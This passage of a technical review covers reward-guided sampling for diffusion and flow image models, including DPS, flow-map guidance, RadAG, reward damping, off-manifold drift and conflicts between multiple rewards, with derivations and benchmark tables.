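v     = model(x, t)              # forward pass, storing intermediate values
x1    = x + (1 - t) * v          # predicted endpoint
image = decoder(x1)              # latent to pixels
score = reward(image)
d     = gradient(score, x)       # back through reward, decoder and model
x     = x + h * (v + w * (1 - t) / t * d)
```

At t = 0 the last line divides by zero, so an implementation has to cap the factor or start guiding at a later step. For cov-A, the gradient is with respect to x1 instead of x, and the backward pass stops before it reaches the model.

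Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, timed each stage of DPS on FLUX.2-klein-4B, a text-to-image model that needs only four steps. They guided it with PickScore, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. One image took 2.75 seconds on a single graphics card:

| Stage, summed over four steps | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generative model, forward | 0.52 |
| Decoder and reward model, forward | 0.50 |
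| Decoder and reward model, backward | 0.48 |
| Generative model, backward | 1.13 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The unguided model took 0.61 seconds, so guidance made it about 4.5 times slower. The backward pass through the generative model took more time than any other part, partly because Jeon and Kim saved memory by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them all. DPS still needed 35 GiB of memory for a batch of four images. A method that picks the best of several candidates at each step, and so needs no backward pass, used 13 GiB.

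### How large the error can be

Feng and colleagues bound the distance between the exact field and the approximation, before any further simplification of Σ:

‖error‖² ≤ (κ·s²·d / exp(r(x̂₁)))²·(C₁ + C₂)

C₁ is the squared length of the guided velocity, and C₂ is a quarter of the average squared length of x₁ − x₀. The other four factors come from what the first-order expansion leaves out:

- κ is the largest curvature of exp(r). If exp(r) were a straight line, the expansion would be exact. A reward that changes sharply makes κ large.
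- s² is the largest variance of the endpoints in any direction. The expansion is accurate near x̂₁, so its error grows as the endpoints spread out.
- d is the number of values in the sample, since errors in separate directions can add up. This factor is pessimistic for images, whose endpoints vary substantially in far fewer than d directions.
- exp(r(x̂₁)) is in the denominator, so the bound is worst when the predicted endpoint scores badly compared with other points. Adding a constant to the reward has no effect, because it scales κ and exp(r(x̂₁)) equally.

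The bound helps identify what makes guidance unreliable, but it is too loose to estimate the size of the error. In the Gaussian example with target 3, at x = 0 and t = 0, it allows an error of about 33,000, while the actual error is 4. The proof also has a gap because it bounds the average of ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖⁴ by the square of the average of ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖², which can be smaller, so the stated constants don't hold in general.

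Guidance is least reliable in the early steps. At t = 0 the noisy point contains no information about its endpoint, so s² is the variance of the whole dataset and x̂₁ is the average of everything the model can produce. A reward model trained on finished pictures is then given a blurry image to score. In the Gaussian example, the approximate guidance is much too strong early on, and solving the guided ODE gives samples with mean 3.23 and variance 0.14 instead of 2 and 0.33. The mean even exceeds the target of 3, where the reward is highest.

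With large rewards, the approximation fails differently, by steering the sampler far outside the range of the data. The exact field steers toward x̃₁, a weighted average of possible endpoints, which always lies within that range. The approximation steers toward x̂₁ + Σ·∇r(x̂₁), which can lie outside it. In the two-number example, if the reward gap between −1 and +1 rises from 2 to 10, the exact target is −1.00, but the approximate target is 0.38 − 0.856 × 5 = −3.90. Doubling the reward doubles the approximate push, while the exact push levels off once the best endpoint dominates the average.

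### Looking ahead with a flow map

One remedy is to evaluate the reward at a realistic endpoint instead of an average. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a flow map, a network trained to jump from a noisy point to where the ODE would later take it. X(x, t) denotes the predicted endpoint. For the point 0.2 in the two-number example, X is +1, a real data point, whereas the average x̂₁ is 0.38.

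Their method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), doesn't aim at the tilted distribution. It looks for the guidance along a single path that maximises

r(x₁) − ∫ ‖g‖²/(2λ) dt

which is the final reward minus the effort of steering. The exact solution depends on where the guided path will end, which is unknown during sampling. For weak guidance, or for a sampler that plans only its next small push, the solution simplifies to

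g(x, t) = λ·(∂X/∂x)ᵀ·∇r(X(x, t))

Replacing X with x̂₁ gives the DPS gradient, so Huang and colleagues argue that DPS is more naturally understood as a coarse version of this control problem than as an attempt to sample from the tilted distribution.

The variant FMRG-J computes the formula as written, while FMRG-E drops the derivative of X to avoid the backward pass, as FlowChef does. Each FMRG-E step would normally need two network calls, one to look ahead and one to advance. The sampler can save a call by moving part of the way along the straight line toward the endpoint it has already computed. Huang and colleagues used this shortcut to restore damaged images with 3 model evaluations in total, and FMRG-E matched or beat methods that used 2 to 10 times as many.

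The better look-ahead also improved the results when every method ran at its best settings. The methods were compared on enlarging small photographs of dogs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones as a group. DPS had an FID of 60.0, against 29.5 for FMRG-J. Among methods that skip the backward pass, FlowChef had 43.3 and FMRG-E had 25.5.

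Following text prompts took more evaluations. The GenEval benchmark uses object detectors to check whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions in its prompt. Huang and colleagues guided a flow map made from the image model FLUX.1-dev with a mix of preference and text-matching rewards:

| Method | Model evaluations | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unguided | 50 | 0.662 |
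| Flow map, unguided | 8 | 0.668 |
| Flow map, best of several unguided samples | 128 | 0.758 |
| FMTT, which steers many samples together | 1,400 | 0.771 |
| FMRG-E | 100 | 0.766 |
| FMRG-J | 20 | 0.770 |
| FMRG-J | 100 | 0.800 |

At 100 evaluations, keeping the derivative added about 3.5 points out of 100. It made much less difference for image restoration. Huang and colleagues attribute this to where the rewards peak. A restoration reward peaks near a real photograph, while a large preference model may give its highest scores to images unlike any real one. The derivative of X suppresses directions that lead away from the data, much as Σ does, so it matters more for preference rewards.

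The flow map has drawbacks too. It predicts only one of the endpoints that x might have come from. In the two-number example, every positive point leads to +1, so the derivative of X is zero and FMRG-J gives no guidance, however much higher the reward at −1 is. The method also reduces variety. In the Gaussian example, if λ is chosen so that the guided samples have the tilted mean of 2, their variance is 1/9 instead of 1/3.

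Huang and colleagues recommend stopping the guidance early to preserve variety, and stopping at t = 0.25 raised GenEval scores at every budget they tried. But by their formulas for the Gaussian example, stopping early is equivalent to guiding the whole way with a smaller λ, so it restores variety only by lowering the reward. FMRG also needs a trained flow map, which is harder to find than an ordinary flow model, and FMRG-J used about 48 GB of memory for 512 by 512 pixel images.

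### Cheaper gradients

Other recent methods keep the predicted endpoint, along with its errors, and reduce the cost of differentiating through the model. In November 2026 Jeon and Kim introduced Reward-Adversarial Attention Guidance (RadAG), which stops the backward pass near the end of the network. Image transformers process a picture through a stack of blocks, and in each block a set of numbers called attention logits controls how much each part of the picture draws on every other part. RadAG works as follows:

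1. Run the model and score the predicted endpoint as usual.
2. Differentiate the score back to the attention logits of one late block, and stop there.
3. Shift those logits in the direction that lowers the reward, and rerun only the last few blocks to get a deliberately worse velocity, v_adv.
4. Move away from the worse velocity by using v + w·(v − v_adv).

Jeon and Kim prove that this raises the reward of the predicted endpoint if the shift is small enough. The guidance can change the velocity only in ways that the late attention block can produce. This restriction acts as a filter, but a different one from the endpoint covariance, and there is no guarantee that the resulting samples follow the tilted distribution.

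On FLUX.2-klein-4B, RadAG reran 4 of the 25 blocks. This cut the model's backward pass from 1.13 seconds to 0.19 and added 0.10 for the rerun, so an image took 1.91 seconds instead of 2.75. Memory use stayed about the same. The average PickScore was 22.89 without guidance, 23.03 with DPS, 24.21 with FreeDoM and 25.29 with RadAG. ImageReward, a preference model not used for steering, also rose, from 1.07 without guidance to 1.20 with RadAG.

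The advantage depends on the architecture. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, another transformer, RadAG took 7.5 seconds per image against 10.3 for DPS, but FreeDoM reached a higher PickScore in 17.1 seconds. SDXL uses an older architecture, the U-Net, and RadAG worked best on SDXL's middle block. The backward pass still had to cross half the network, so RadAG saved almost no time. Its PickScore was also slightly lower than DPS's.

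Finite differences avoid the backward pass through the model altogether. Jeon and Kim describe a method of this kind called LAGS. In terms of the predicted endpoint, the idea is to nudge the noisy point a small distance ε along the reward gradient d = ∇r(x̂₁) and see how the prediction changes:

(∂x̂₁/∂x)·d ≈ (x̂₁(x + ε·d) − x̂₁(x))/ε

A backward pass would multiply d by the transpose of the derivative. For a perfectly trained model, multiplying d by the derivative itself gives the same result, because the derivative is proportional to a covariance matrix, which is symmetric. Computing this product takes one more forward pass per step. QGF, a method for steering robot policies, simplifies this further by replacing the derivative with the identity, as FlowChef does.

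Jeon and Kim didn't test LAGS, QGF or FlowChef, so it isn't known how RadAG compares with the rivals that need the least computation. Going by their timings for DPS on FLUX.2-klein-4B, a finite difference would take roughly 2.1 seconds per image, because it would replace 1.13 seconds of backward computation with about 0.52 seconds of forward computation. The identity would remove those 1.13 seconds entirely and take about 1.6 seconds, less than RadAG, but it wouldn't filter the reward gradient.

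## Why steering by a single reward already distorts samples

Strong guidance from one reward can produce garish, repetitive or broken images even when no other reward conflicts with it. The sampler's estimate of the guidance may be biased, the reward's gradient may point away from realistic samples, or the reward may give high scores to the wrong samples. Exact guidance would fix the first two problems but not the third, because it would still steer towards the samples that a faulty reward scores highly.

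### Bias in the guidance estimate

The exact guidance field follows the gradient of the value function V = log E[exp(r(x₁)) | xₜ]. A practical sampler draws k possible endpoints, or particles, and puts them into the formula:

V̂ = log( (1/k)·Σᵢ exp(r(x₁⁽ⁱ⁾)) )

With one particle, the logarithm and exponential in the plug-in estimate cancel, leaving V̂ = r(x₁⁽¹⁾). The sampler then follows the gradient of the reward at a single random endpoint, which on average is the gradient of the expected reward E[r(x₁) | xₜ] instead of V. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that as the steps shrink, the random errors of successive steps cancel but the average error remains, so the samples still follow the wrong distribution.

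They also calculate its error for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, using the memoryless schedule. The data have mean μ and variance w, the reward is −λ(x − a)², and q = λw.

| | Share of the distance from μ to a that the mean moves | Variance as a share of w |
|---|---|---|
| Exact guidance | 2q/(1 + 2q) | 1/(1 + 2q) |
| One particle | √(πq)·e^(−q)·erfi(√q) | e^(−2q) |

Here erfi(z) is (2/√π) times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z. Some values:

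| λw | Mean, exact | Mean, one particle | Variance, exact | Variance, one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

When guidance is weak, the one-particle estimate is nearly right. At λw = 1, exact guidance moves the mean two thirds of the way to the reward's peak, while the one-particle estimate moves it past the peak and leaves less than half of the correct variance. DPS, which uses the reward's slope at the predicted endpoint, gives the same result as the one-particle estimate in this example. The slope of a quadratic reward is linear, so its average over the endpoints equals its value at the average endpoint.

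With μ = 0, w = 1, a = 3 and λ = 1, the average reward rises from −1.33 under exact guidance to −0.19 with one particle. But the KL penalty for diverging from the model's distribution also rises, from 2.22 to 5.78, so reward minus penalty falls from −3.55 to −5.97. Reward hacking can therefore occur without a complicated neural reward or a badly trained model.

Turning down the strength doesn't fix this either. With λ = 0.44, the one-particle mean is correct, but the variance is 0.41 instead of 0.33. The plug-in estimate also moves samples poorly between well-separated clusters, and correcting this requires selecting among many samples.

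### Why extra particles help so little

For a quadratic reward, exact guidance uses the reward's slope at the reweighted endpoint x̃₁, which is closer to the target than the predicted endpoint. In the example at t = 0, x̃₁ is 2 and the slope there is 2. Guidance estimated with one particle uses, on average, the slope at the predicted endpoint, which is 6.

With k particles, the sampler uses the slope at a reward-weighted average of k draws, which can't lie beyond the farthest draw. For a standard Gaussian, the farthest of k draws is on average at most √(2·log k) from the center. With eight draws, that mean distance is 1.42, so the slope is on average still at least 2 × (3 − 1.42) ≈ 3.2, not 2. If the target were at 10 instead of 3, x̃₁ would be 6.7, and getting that far from the center would take more than four billion particles.

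Dandapanthula and Boffi turn this argument into a bound on the final samples. The k-particle sampler ends within C·√(log k) of the one-particle sampler when both start from the same noise. The constant C depends on the reward strength and the data's covariance but not on k. This bound limits how much extra particles can correct the samples, though a few may still be enough when the bias is small.

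### Damping the reward

The exact gradient in this example has the denominator 1 + 2λsₜ², where sₜ² is the variance of the endpoints that xₜ can still reach. The average one-particle gradient is the same except that it lacks this denominator, which depends on t but not on x. Replacing λ in the one-particle estimate with

λₜ = λ/(1 + 2λsₜ²), where sₜ² = (1 − t)²w/((1 − t)² + t²w)

makes the two gradients equal at every point and every time. The velocity field is then the exact one, and with small steps the samples follow the tilted distribution. The correction is strongest at the start and fades as t approaches 1, like the one in ΠGDM. Dandapanthula and Boffi call it reward damping, and it adds no computation.

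The derivation requires the same variance in every direction. If some directions vary more than others, the correct factor is a matrix, which a single number can only approximate. For real images the variance is unknown, so the user picks a standard deviation σ by trial and error. In a two-dimensional test with a reward that had two peaks, damping only partly corrected the bias. Damping doesn't carry over to flow map reward guidance, which never overshoots the peak in the Gaussian example but shrinks the variance to e^(−2πλ√w). No schedule of numbers makes that method's guidance exact.

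Takakura and colleagues avoid the bias with Steepest Guidance, a method that deliberately climbs the expected reward. In the Gaussian example at λw = 1, their sampler, which adds fresh noise, would move the mean 0.86 of the way to the peak and cut the variance to 0.25. A regularised version adds more noise and a pull towards the model's denser regions. When they steered images to be bluer, this version gave a better trade-off between blueness and ImageReward, which they did not use for steering.

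They also tested an estimator that weights endpoints by reward and differentiates only their probabilities, so it needs no reward gradient. It is also biased with few samples, even for Gaussian data and a linear reward, where the plug-in estimate is unbiased.

### The damping experiment on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi tried damping on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev at 512 by 512 pixels and 28 steps. The particles came from a Diamond map, a network that draws plausible endpoints quickly. The sampler applied guidance at five steps, and the reward for three prompts was ImageReward. The settings below include the strength that the damping formula gives at t = 0.

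| Prompt | Plain λ | Weaker λ | λ with eight particles | Damped λ and σ | Damped strength at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeologist with a brush | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100, 0.15 | 18 |
| Outdoor market | 50 | 30 | 50 | 100, 0.05 | 67 |
| Miner above and below ground | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100, 0.10 | 33 |

Plain guidance left out the archaeologist's brush, brightened the market's lamps but not its stalls, and did not split the miner's scene in two as instructed. Damped guidance included the brush, brightened the market evenly and split the miner's scene. Generating a guided image took 11 to 23 seconds with one particle and 37 to 76 seconds with eight.

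The evidence consists of four pictures per condition, with no average ImageReward scores and no measure of fidelity. The settings also make it hard to say why the pictures improved. With such small values of σ, the damping hardly changes until late in sampling, and at t = 0.8 the strengths are still 23, 68 and 37. The damped runs were therefore close to plain guidance at a constant, different strength. For the archaeologist and the miner, that strength was below any that the plain runs used, so it's unclear whether damping or weaker guidance improved those pictures. In the market example, by contrast, the damped guidance was stronger than the plain guidance throughout.

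The implementation also rescales every guidance gradient to unit length. This discards the gradient's size, so λ no longer has the same meaning as in the derivation.

A related experiment does have numbers. The reward was the answer of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to the question of whether a picture of a diner clearly showed a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". Over 20 images per condition, the model's average probability of a yes was as follows, with ranges of two standard errors:

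| Guidance | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| One particle, λ = 100 | 0.63 ± 0.10 |
| Eight particles, λ = 50 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| One particle, damped, λ = 100 and σ = 0.1 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |

Plain guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damped guidance scored clearly higher than plain guidance, but its gain over no guidance is within the margin of error.

### Gradients that point off the manifold

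Even without sampling error, a reward's gradient can push samples away from the data. Suppose realistic samples lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and the reward is r(x, y) = −(x − 2)² + 5y. At the origin its gradient is (4, 5). The tangent part, (4, 0), points along the axis toward realistic samples with higher reward, while the normal part, (0, 5), raises the reward only by leaving the axis. The term 5y has no effect on exact guidance, because every endpoint the model can produce has y = 0. A method that follows the reward's gradient without the endpoint covariance, such as cov-A, applies both parts.

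A perfect model would undo the damage, because its vertical velocity at height y is −y/(1 − t), which brings every point back to the axis by t = 1. Even under a constant upward push c, the height is −c·(1 − t)·log(1 − t), which also goes to zero. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) generalizes this idea to cases where denoising moves a point roughly to the nearest place on the manifold. A guidance step followed by a denoising step then behaves much like gradient ascent with a projection back onto the manifold.

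Lasting damage has to come from two other sources. The final sampling step adds a push that no later step corrects, and the network makes errors on inputs unlike its training data.

*Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) uses a result of Chung and colleagues to locate the training data. If clean data fill a flat n-dimensional region of a D-dimensional space, noisy points at time t concentrate at a distance of about (1 − t)·√(D − n) from that region scaled by t. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels at t = 0.5, with n much smaller than D, the distance is about 111 and typically varies by only 0.35, so the network learns from points in a thin shell.

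Late in sampling, the shell lies close to the data, and a small error in a sample's position can sharply lower its density. In the plane example, a displacement of 0.1 in the normal direction lowers the log-density by 0.1²/(2(1 − t)²), which is 0.02 at t = 0.5 and 50 at t = 0.99.

### Adversarial gradients

The gradients of neural reward models tend to have large components normal to the data manifold, because the models' training data contain almost no off-manifold examples to constrain them there. Many tiny changes can also add up to a large change in the score. If a score changes by 0.01 per unit change in each pixel value, moving all 49,152 values by an invisible 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 4.9 to it. Gradients that raise the score through such changes are called adversarial, after the faint perturbations that fool image classifiers.

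Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, visualised these gradients by starting from random backgrounds and taking 1,000 gradient steps towards a class such as "goldfinch", without a generative model. Gradients from an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, trained on clean photographs, produced no recognisable bird, while those from a classifier trained on images at every noise level produced patterns that resembled the class. In a guided diffusion run aimed at an indigo bird, the classifier's loss became low, indicating a good match, even though the guidance had failed.

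Noise helps because it averages out fine patterns. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss never exceeds C, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a slope of at most C·√(2/π)/σ, even if the original loss has jumps. Averaging over noise directly would take too many copies of each image, so they average the gradient over random image transformations of the predicted endpoint. This removes most of the effect of a pattern that raises the score only at one exact alignment of pixels. The method needs several passes through the scorer at each step, and a pattern that survives the transformations can still inflate the score.

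### Projecting the gradient back

A more direct remedy is to remove the part of the reward gradient that is normal to the data manifold. Manifold-preserving guided diffusion (MPGD; He et al., 2024) applies the gradient to the predicted endpoint and uses an autoencoder to keep the part that lies along the manifold. An autoencoder compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it, so its reconstructions vary mainly in the directions that real images do. MPGD avoids the backward pass through the generative model, but *TAG* (2025) points out that it needs the autoencoder and mainly suits tasks such as image restoration, where a measurement constrains the result.

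*DiffRGD* (2026) objects that MPGD treats the manifold as locally flat and relies on a perfect encoder, and it proposes steps along a curved surface instead. A step of length h along the tangent of a circle with radius R ends about h²/(2R) outside the circle, so large steps leave a curved manifold even when the gradient has no normal component. Early in sampling, the predicted endpoint is also blurry, and an autoencoder trained on sharp images may reconstruct it badly.

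The generative model itself can supply the tangent directions. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) obtains them from the derivative of the score. In directions normal to the manifold, the noise alone determines how fast the density of noisy points falls off, so the score's derivative is close to −1/(1 − t)². Along the manifold, the derivative is closer to zero. The endpoint covariance in DPS contains the same information, as does the derivative of a flow map. Huang and colleagues prove that, for data on a smooth manifold, multiplying the reward gradient by the transposed derivative of an exact flow map removes its entire component normal to the manifold at the endpoint.

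FMRG-J includes this projection and FMRG-E omits it. The projection clearly helped with preference rewards but gave mixed results in restoring photographs. Across three restoration tasks, each tested on pictures of dogs and of human faces, FMRG-J had better pixel accuracy in all six comparisons but worse FID in five.

Strict projection can also remove too much of the guidance. *ManifoldGD* (2026) splits guidance into tangent and normal parts, and warns that keeping only the tangent part can over-smooth the results by limiting exploration of valid regions. The tubular method of September 2026 allows movement within a tube around the estimated manifold, whose width depends on the noise level. It limits both the normal displacement and the drift that curvature causes.

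Another method, DSG (2024), moves each guided point to a sphere with a fixed radius that matches the typical amount of noise. This is a weak safeguard in high dimensions. At t = 0.5, pushing an image 5 units in one fixed direction moves it by ten standard deviations of the noise in that direction, but increases its distance from the manifold only from about 110.9 to 111.0.

For some scientific data the surface is known exactly. In *Riemannian MeanFlow*, Woo, Skreta and colleagues (2026) generate protein backbones as sets of positions and rotations, and DNA as probabilities over the four bases. Moving along these surfaces always gives valid rotations and probabilities that sum to one. But the protein surface includes every valid rotation, not only those found in real proteins, so a guided backbone can stay on the surface and still be unlike any natural protein.

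### How far guided samples drift

Guidance and projection both depend on an accurate predicted endpoint, and the endpoint's accuracy depends on what the network learned to output. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares networks that predict the noise, the velocity or the clean sample. Converting a noise prediction into an endpoint multiplies its error by (1 − t)/t, which is 9 at t = 0.1. Converting a velocity prediction multiplies its error by 1 − t, and a clean-sample prediction needs no conversion.

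These factors explain why noise prediction does badly early on, but they would slightly favour predicting velocity over clean samples. The argument for predicting clean samples is that the original error is smaller, because clean data vary in only a few dimensions while noise and velocity vary in all D.

To test this, Lee and Lee trained three networks that differed only in whether they predicted the clean sample, the velocity or the noise. The data lay on two crossed lines in a space of up to 512 dimensions. They guided each network with DPS and counted how many of 10,000 samples fell within the distance of the lines that contains 95% of the real data. In 512 dimensions, the share was 93.3% for the clean-sample network, close to the 95% for real data, but 21.5% for the velocity network and 0.5% for the noise network. The low figure for noise may not be due to guidance alone. Lee and Lee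 cite earlier work in which, without external guidance, a noise-predicting model trained directly on pixels had an FID of 372, against 8.62 for a clean-sample model.

They then steered full-size image models towards 143 species of birds, using one classifier to guide and another to evaluate. To detect drift, they measured the FID between the guided images and real photographs of the target species. At settings where the evaluating classifier recognised about 26.6% of the images, the FID was:

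| Model | Network predicts | FID to the target species |
|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | Clean sample | 32.9 |
| SiT | Velocity | 34.7 |
| DiT | Noise | 38.1 |

The classifier recognized the images equally often, but they differed in realism, and stronger guidance widened that difference. PixelFlow, a velocity model that works directly on pixels, improved from 44.1 to 36.2 and then worsened to 47.7, while JiT-H kept improving, to 30.6. DiT reached a higher recognition rate than JiT-H under strong guidance, but many of its images repeated the same poses against dark backgrounds.

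Only DiT and SiT share an architecture and a size, so the 3.4-point difference between them is the least confounded evidence on the effect of the prediction target. JiT-H is larger and works on pixels instead of compressed latents. The results still show why a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of whether guidance succeeded. Lee and Lee found that 15 of 17 recent papers on such methods reported no measure that would reveal drift off the manifold.

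### When the reward itself is wrong

Some distortions would remain even with perfect estimates and no drift. Suppose 1% of a model's pictures have a watermark, and a preference model mistakenly gives those pictures 5 extra points. Exact tilting multiplies their weight by e⁵ ≈ 148, so about 60% of the guided samples have a watermark. Projection can't help, because the model could have made each of these pictures without guidance, so they already lie on the manifold. Damping can't help either, because at best it brings the sampler closer to the tilted distribution.

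The same ambiguity affects some of the FLUX.1 pictures. Dandapanthula and Boffi also steered by blueness, the average blue value minus the red and green, and plain guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur. They attribute this to the biased estimate, and damping kept the fox orange. But the reward measures only colour, so with a large enough λ the exact tilted distribution would also favour blue foxes if the model could produce them. Telling whether the sampler or the reward is at fault requires samples from the exact target, which are available for Gaussians but not for FLUX.1.

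Correcting a faulty reward requires changing the reward or lowering λ. Scaling the whole reward down until the watermark's advantage falls from 5 to 1 would cut the share of watermarked pictures to about 3%, but would weaken every legitimate preference by the same factor. Adding a second reward that subtracts 5 points for a watermark would restore the original 1% and leave the other preferences at full strength.

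## What goes wrong when rewards conflict

A second reward can correct a fault in the first, but it can also pull the sampler in a different direction. Samplers usually compute the guidance for each reward separately and add the results. The sum is exact only in special cases. In other cases, what goes wrong depends on whether the sampler adds exact fields or approximate gradients.

### What addition leaves out

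Let V₁ and V₂ be the value functions of the two rewards taken separately, and V₁₂ the value function of their sum. Since V₁₂ = log E[exp(r₁ + r₂)], adding and subtracting V₁ and V₂ gives

V₁₂ = V₁ + V₂ + C

C = log( E[exp(r₁ + r₂)] / (E[exp(r₁)]·E[exp(r₂)]) )

where every expectation is over the endpoints that xₜ can still reach. Guidance follows gradients, so a sampler that adds the two exact fields omits the gradient of C. This does no harm if C is the same at every noisy point, but otherwise the guidance is wrong.

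In the two-number example, suppose r₁ gives 2 points to −1 and none to +1, and r₂ does the reverse. Every endpoint has a total reward of 2, so tilting by the total changes nothing and the exact guidance for it is zero everywhere. But at the point 0.2 when t = 0.5, the exact guidance is −1.83 for r₁ alone and +1.01 for r₂ alone. Adding them gives −0.82, which is enough to reverse the model's own velocity of 0.36.

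Integrating the summed field from t = 0 to t = 1 sends about 18% of the samples to 0, a value that never occurs in the data. Near 0, the summed guidance is stronger than the model's outward velocity, so points that start close enough to 0 never leave. The network is perfect here and each field is exact for its own reward, so the missing term causes all of this off-manifold drift.

The cruder gradient approximation is correct in this example because the rewards can be written as r₁ = 1 − x and r₂ = 1 + x, so their slopes cancel at every predicted endpoint.

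### The same gap in composed diffusion models

This problem arose earlier in work on combining diffusion models. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, studied products of models, which favour samples that are likely under every model. A diffusion sampler needs the score of the product after noise has blurred it. The obvious method, adding the models' scores at each noise level, instead gives the score of the product of the separately blurred distributions. The two differ, just as blurring two pictures and then multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying them and then blurring. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) explains that composition and adding noise do not commute, and *CMAD* (2026) describes the same error as moving a logarithm inside an integral.

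In steering, tilting p by r₁ alone gives a distribution p₁, and tilting it by r₂ alone gives p₂. Tilting it by both gives p₁·p₂/p, up to a constant. Linhart, Cardoso and colleagues (2024) derived the missing term for combinations of this kind in *Diffusion posterior sampling for simulation-based inference in tall data settings*. They wanted to infer a simulator's settings from many observations, using a network trained on one observation at a time. With two observations, their term is the gradient of C in different notation. It generally has no closed form, so they approximate it by treating the endpoint distributions as Gaussian.

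Du and colleagues attribute the failure to the sampler, so they change it and keep the models. At each noise level, the summed score is the correct score of some distribution, and these distributions approach the right product as the noise vanishes. In guidance terms, the distributions are pₜ·exp(V₁ + V₂), and at t = 1 each V equals its reward, so the final distribution is the tilted one. An ordinary sampler doesn't follow this sequence, so Du and colleagues add Markov chain Monte Carlo steps, small random moves that bring the samples toward each distribution before the noise drops further.

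Another remedy is to weight samples, as in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025). Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, derive general rules for the weights. Applied to two exact guidance fields under the memoryless schedule, their rules make the logarithm of each sample's weight grow at the rate

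σₜ²·(∇V₁ · ∇V₂)

apart from terms that are the same for every sample. A sample gains weight where the two gradients agree and loses it where they oppose each other. Only relative weights count, though. If the dot product is −5 everywhere, every sample loses the same amount and no correction is needed. The error from adding exact fields therefore depends on how the dot product varies between samples, which the angle at a single point can't reveal.

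Adding is also exact when the rewards concern separate parts of a sample. Suppose r₁ scores only the left half of an image and r₂ only the right half, and the model generates the halves independently. The expectation of exp(r₁ + r₂) then splits into a product, so C = 0. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for composed diffusion models. The models' contributions are perpendicular in that setting, but Bradley and colleagues point out that perpendicularity alone doesn't guarantee a correct result.

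A test of this idea combined a model of yellow objects with models of objects in other colours. Yellow objects differed from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. The combination worked with blue, cyan and magenta objects, whose blue channel resembled the background's, and failed with brown, grey, green and red ones. A correct combination exists for every pair of colours, but more elaborate samplers also failed to reach it. One possible reason is that a composed distribution can change abruptly as the noise decreases, even when each of its components changes smoothly.

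### Lost driving force and false equilibria

Yu and colleagues explain the problems caused by conflicting rewards in terms of the angle between their gradients. Let gⱼ be the gradient of reward j at the predicted endpoint, taken with respect to the noisy point, and let φⱼₖ be the angle between gⱼ and gₖ. They call two gradients misaligned whenever 1 − cos φⱼₖ is above zero, which is true unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction.

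If all the gradients pointed the same way, the length of their sum would be the sum of their lengths. Yu and colleagues compare the square of that length with the square of the actual one:

(Σ|gⱼ|)² − |Σgⱼ|² = 2·Σ |gⱼ||gₖ|(1 − cos φⱼₖ)

where the sum on the right runs over pairs of rewards. They call this difference energy dissipation and describe it as a loss of driving force. For two gradients of length 1:

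| Angle | Length of the sum | Squared length | Lost driving force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When the reward gradients point in opposite directions (180° apart) and cancel, the sampler gets no guidance, although each reward on its own would push it. If the total reward also falls off in every direction from such a point, the guidance nearby pushes the sampler towards it. Yu and colleagues call the point a spurious local minimum, or an energy trap, if some other point has a higher total reward. They illustrate this with two rewards that each have two equally good peaks, one of which they share. The trap forms away from the shared peak, where the gradients cancel.

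A one-dimensional example shows how good or bad such a point can be. Let r₁ have peaks at −1 and 10, and r₂ at +1 and 10, all Gaussian with height 1 and standard deviation 1.5. The best point is 10, where the total is 2. But the total also has a peak of 1.60 at 0, where the rewards' slopes of −0.36 and +0.36 cancel and each reward is at 80% of its maximum. If the model produces only −1, +1 and 10, the gradients of the total at −1 and +1 both push towards 0, where there are no data.

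With narrower peaks (standard deviation 0.5), the point 0 is instead a dip between the two peaks, and the false equilibria are at −1 and +1. At each, one reward is fully satisfied and the other has almost no slope, so a sampler can get stuck there without any noticeable conflict. The starting point therefore matters. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) gives an example in which gradient guidance starting at −2 settles on a local maximum at 0, and it recommends trying several starting points.

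Yu and colleagues go further and say that guided samples end at stable equilibria of the total reward. This leaves out the model's velocity, which keeps moving a point after the guidance has cancelled, and the fact that sampling stops at t = 1. In the Gaussian example with its target at 3, plain gradient guidance spreads the samples around a mean of 3.23 instead of collecting them at the only equilibrium. A false equilibrium can still damage samples by drawing them towards a region where the network is inaccurate.

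### The error bound for several rewards

Yu and colleagues turn this account into a bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the tilted distribution and the one the sampler produces. This is the average squared distance that samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, if matched as economically as possible. Up to constants, the bound for G rewards is the sum of three terms:

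- **Coupling shift:** C₀·∫ E[(P − 1)²] dt, where P is the coupling ratio and C₀ depends on the model's velocity. It is zero when training pairs noise and data independently.
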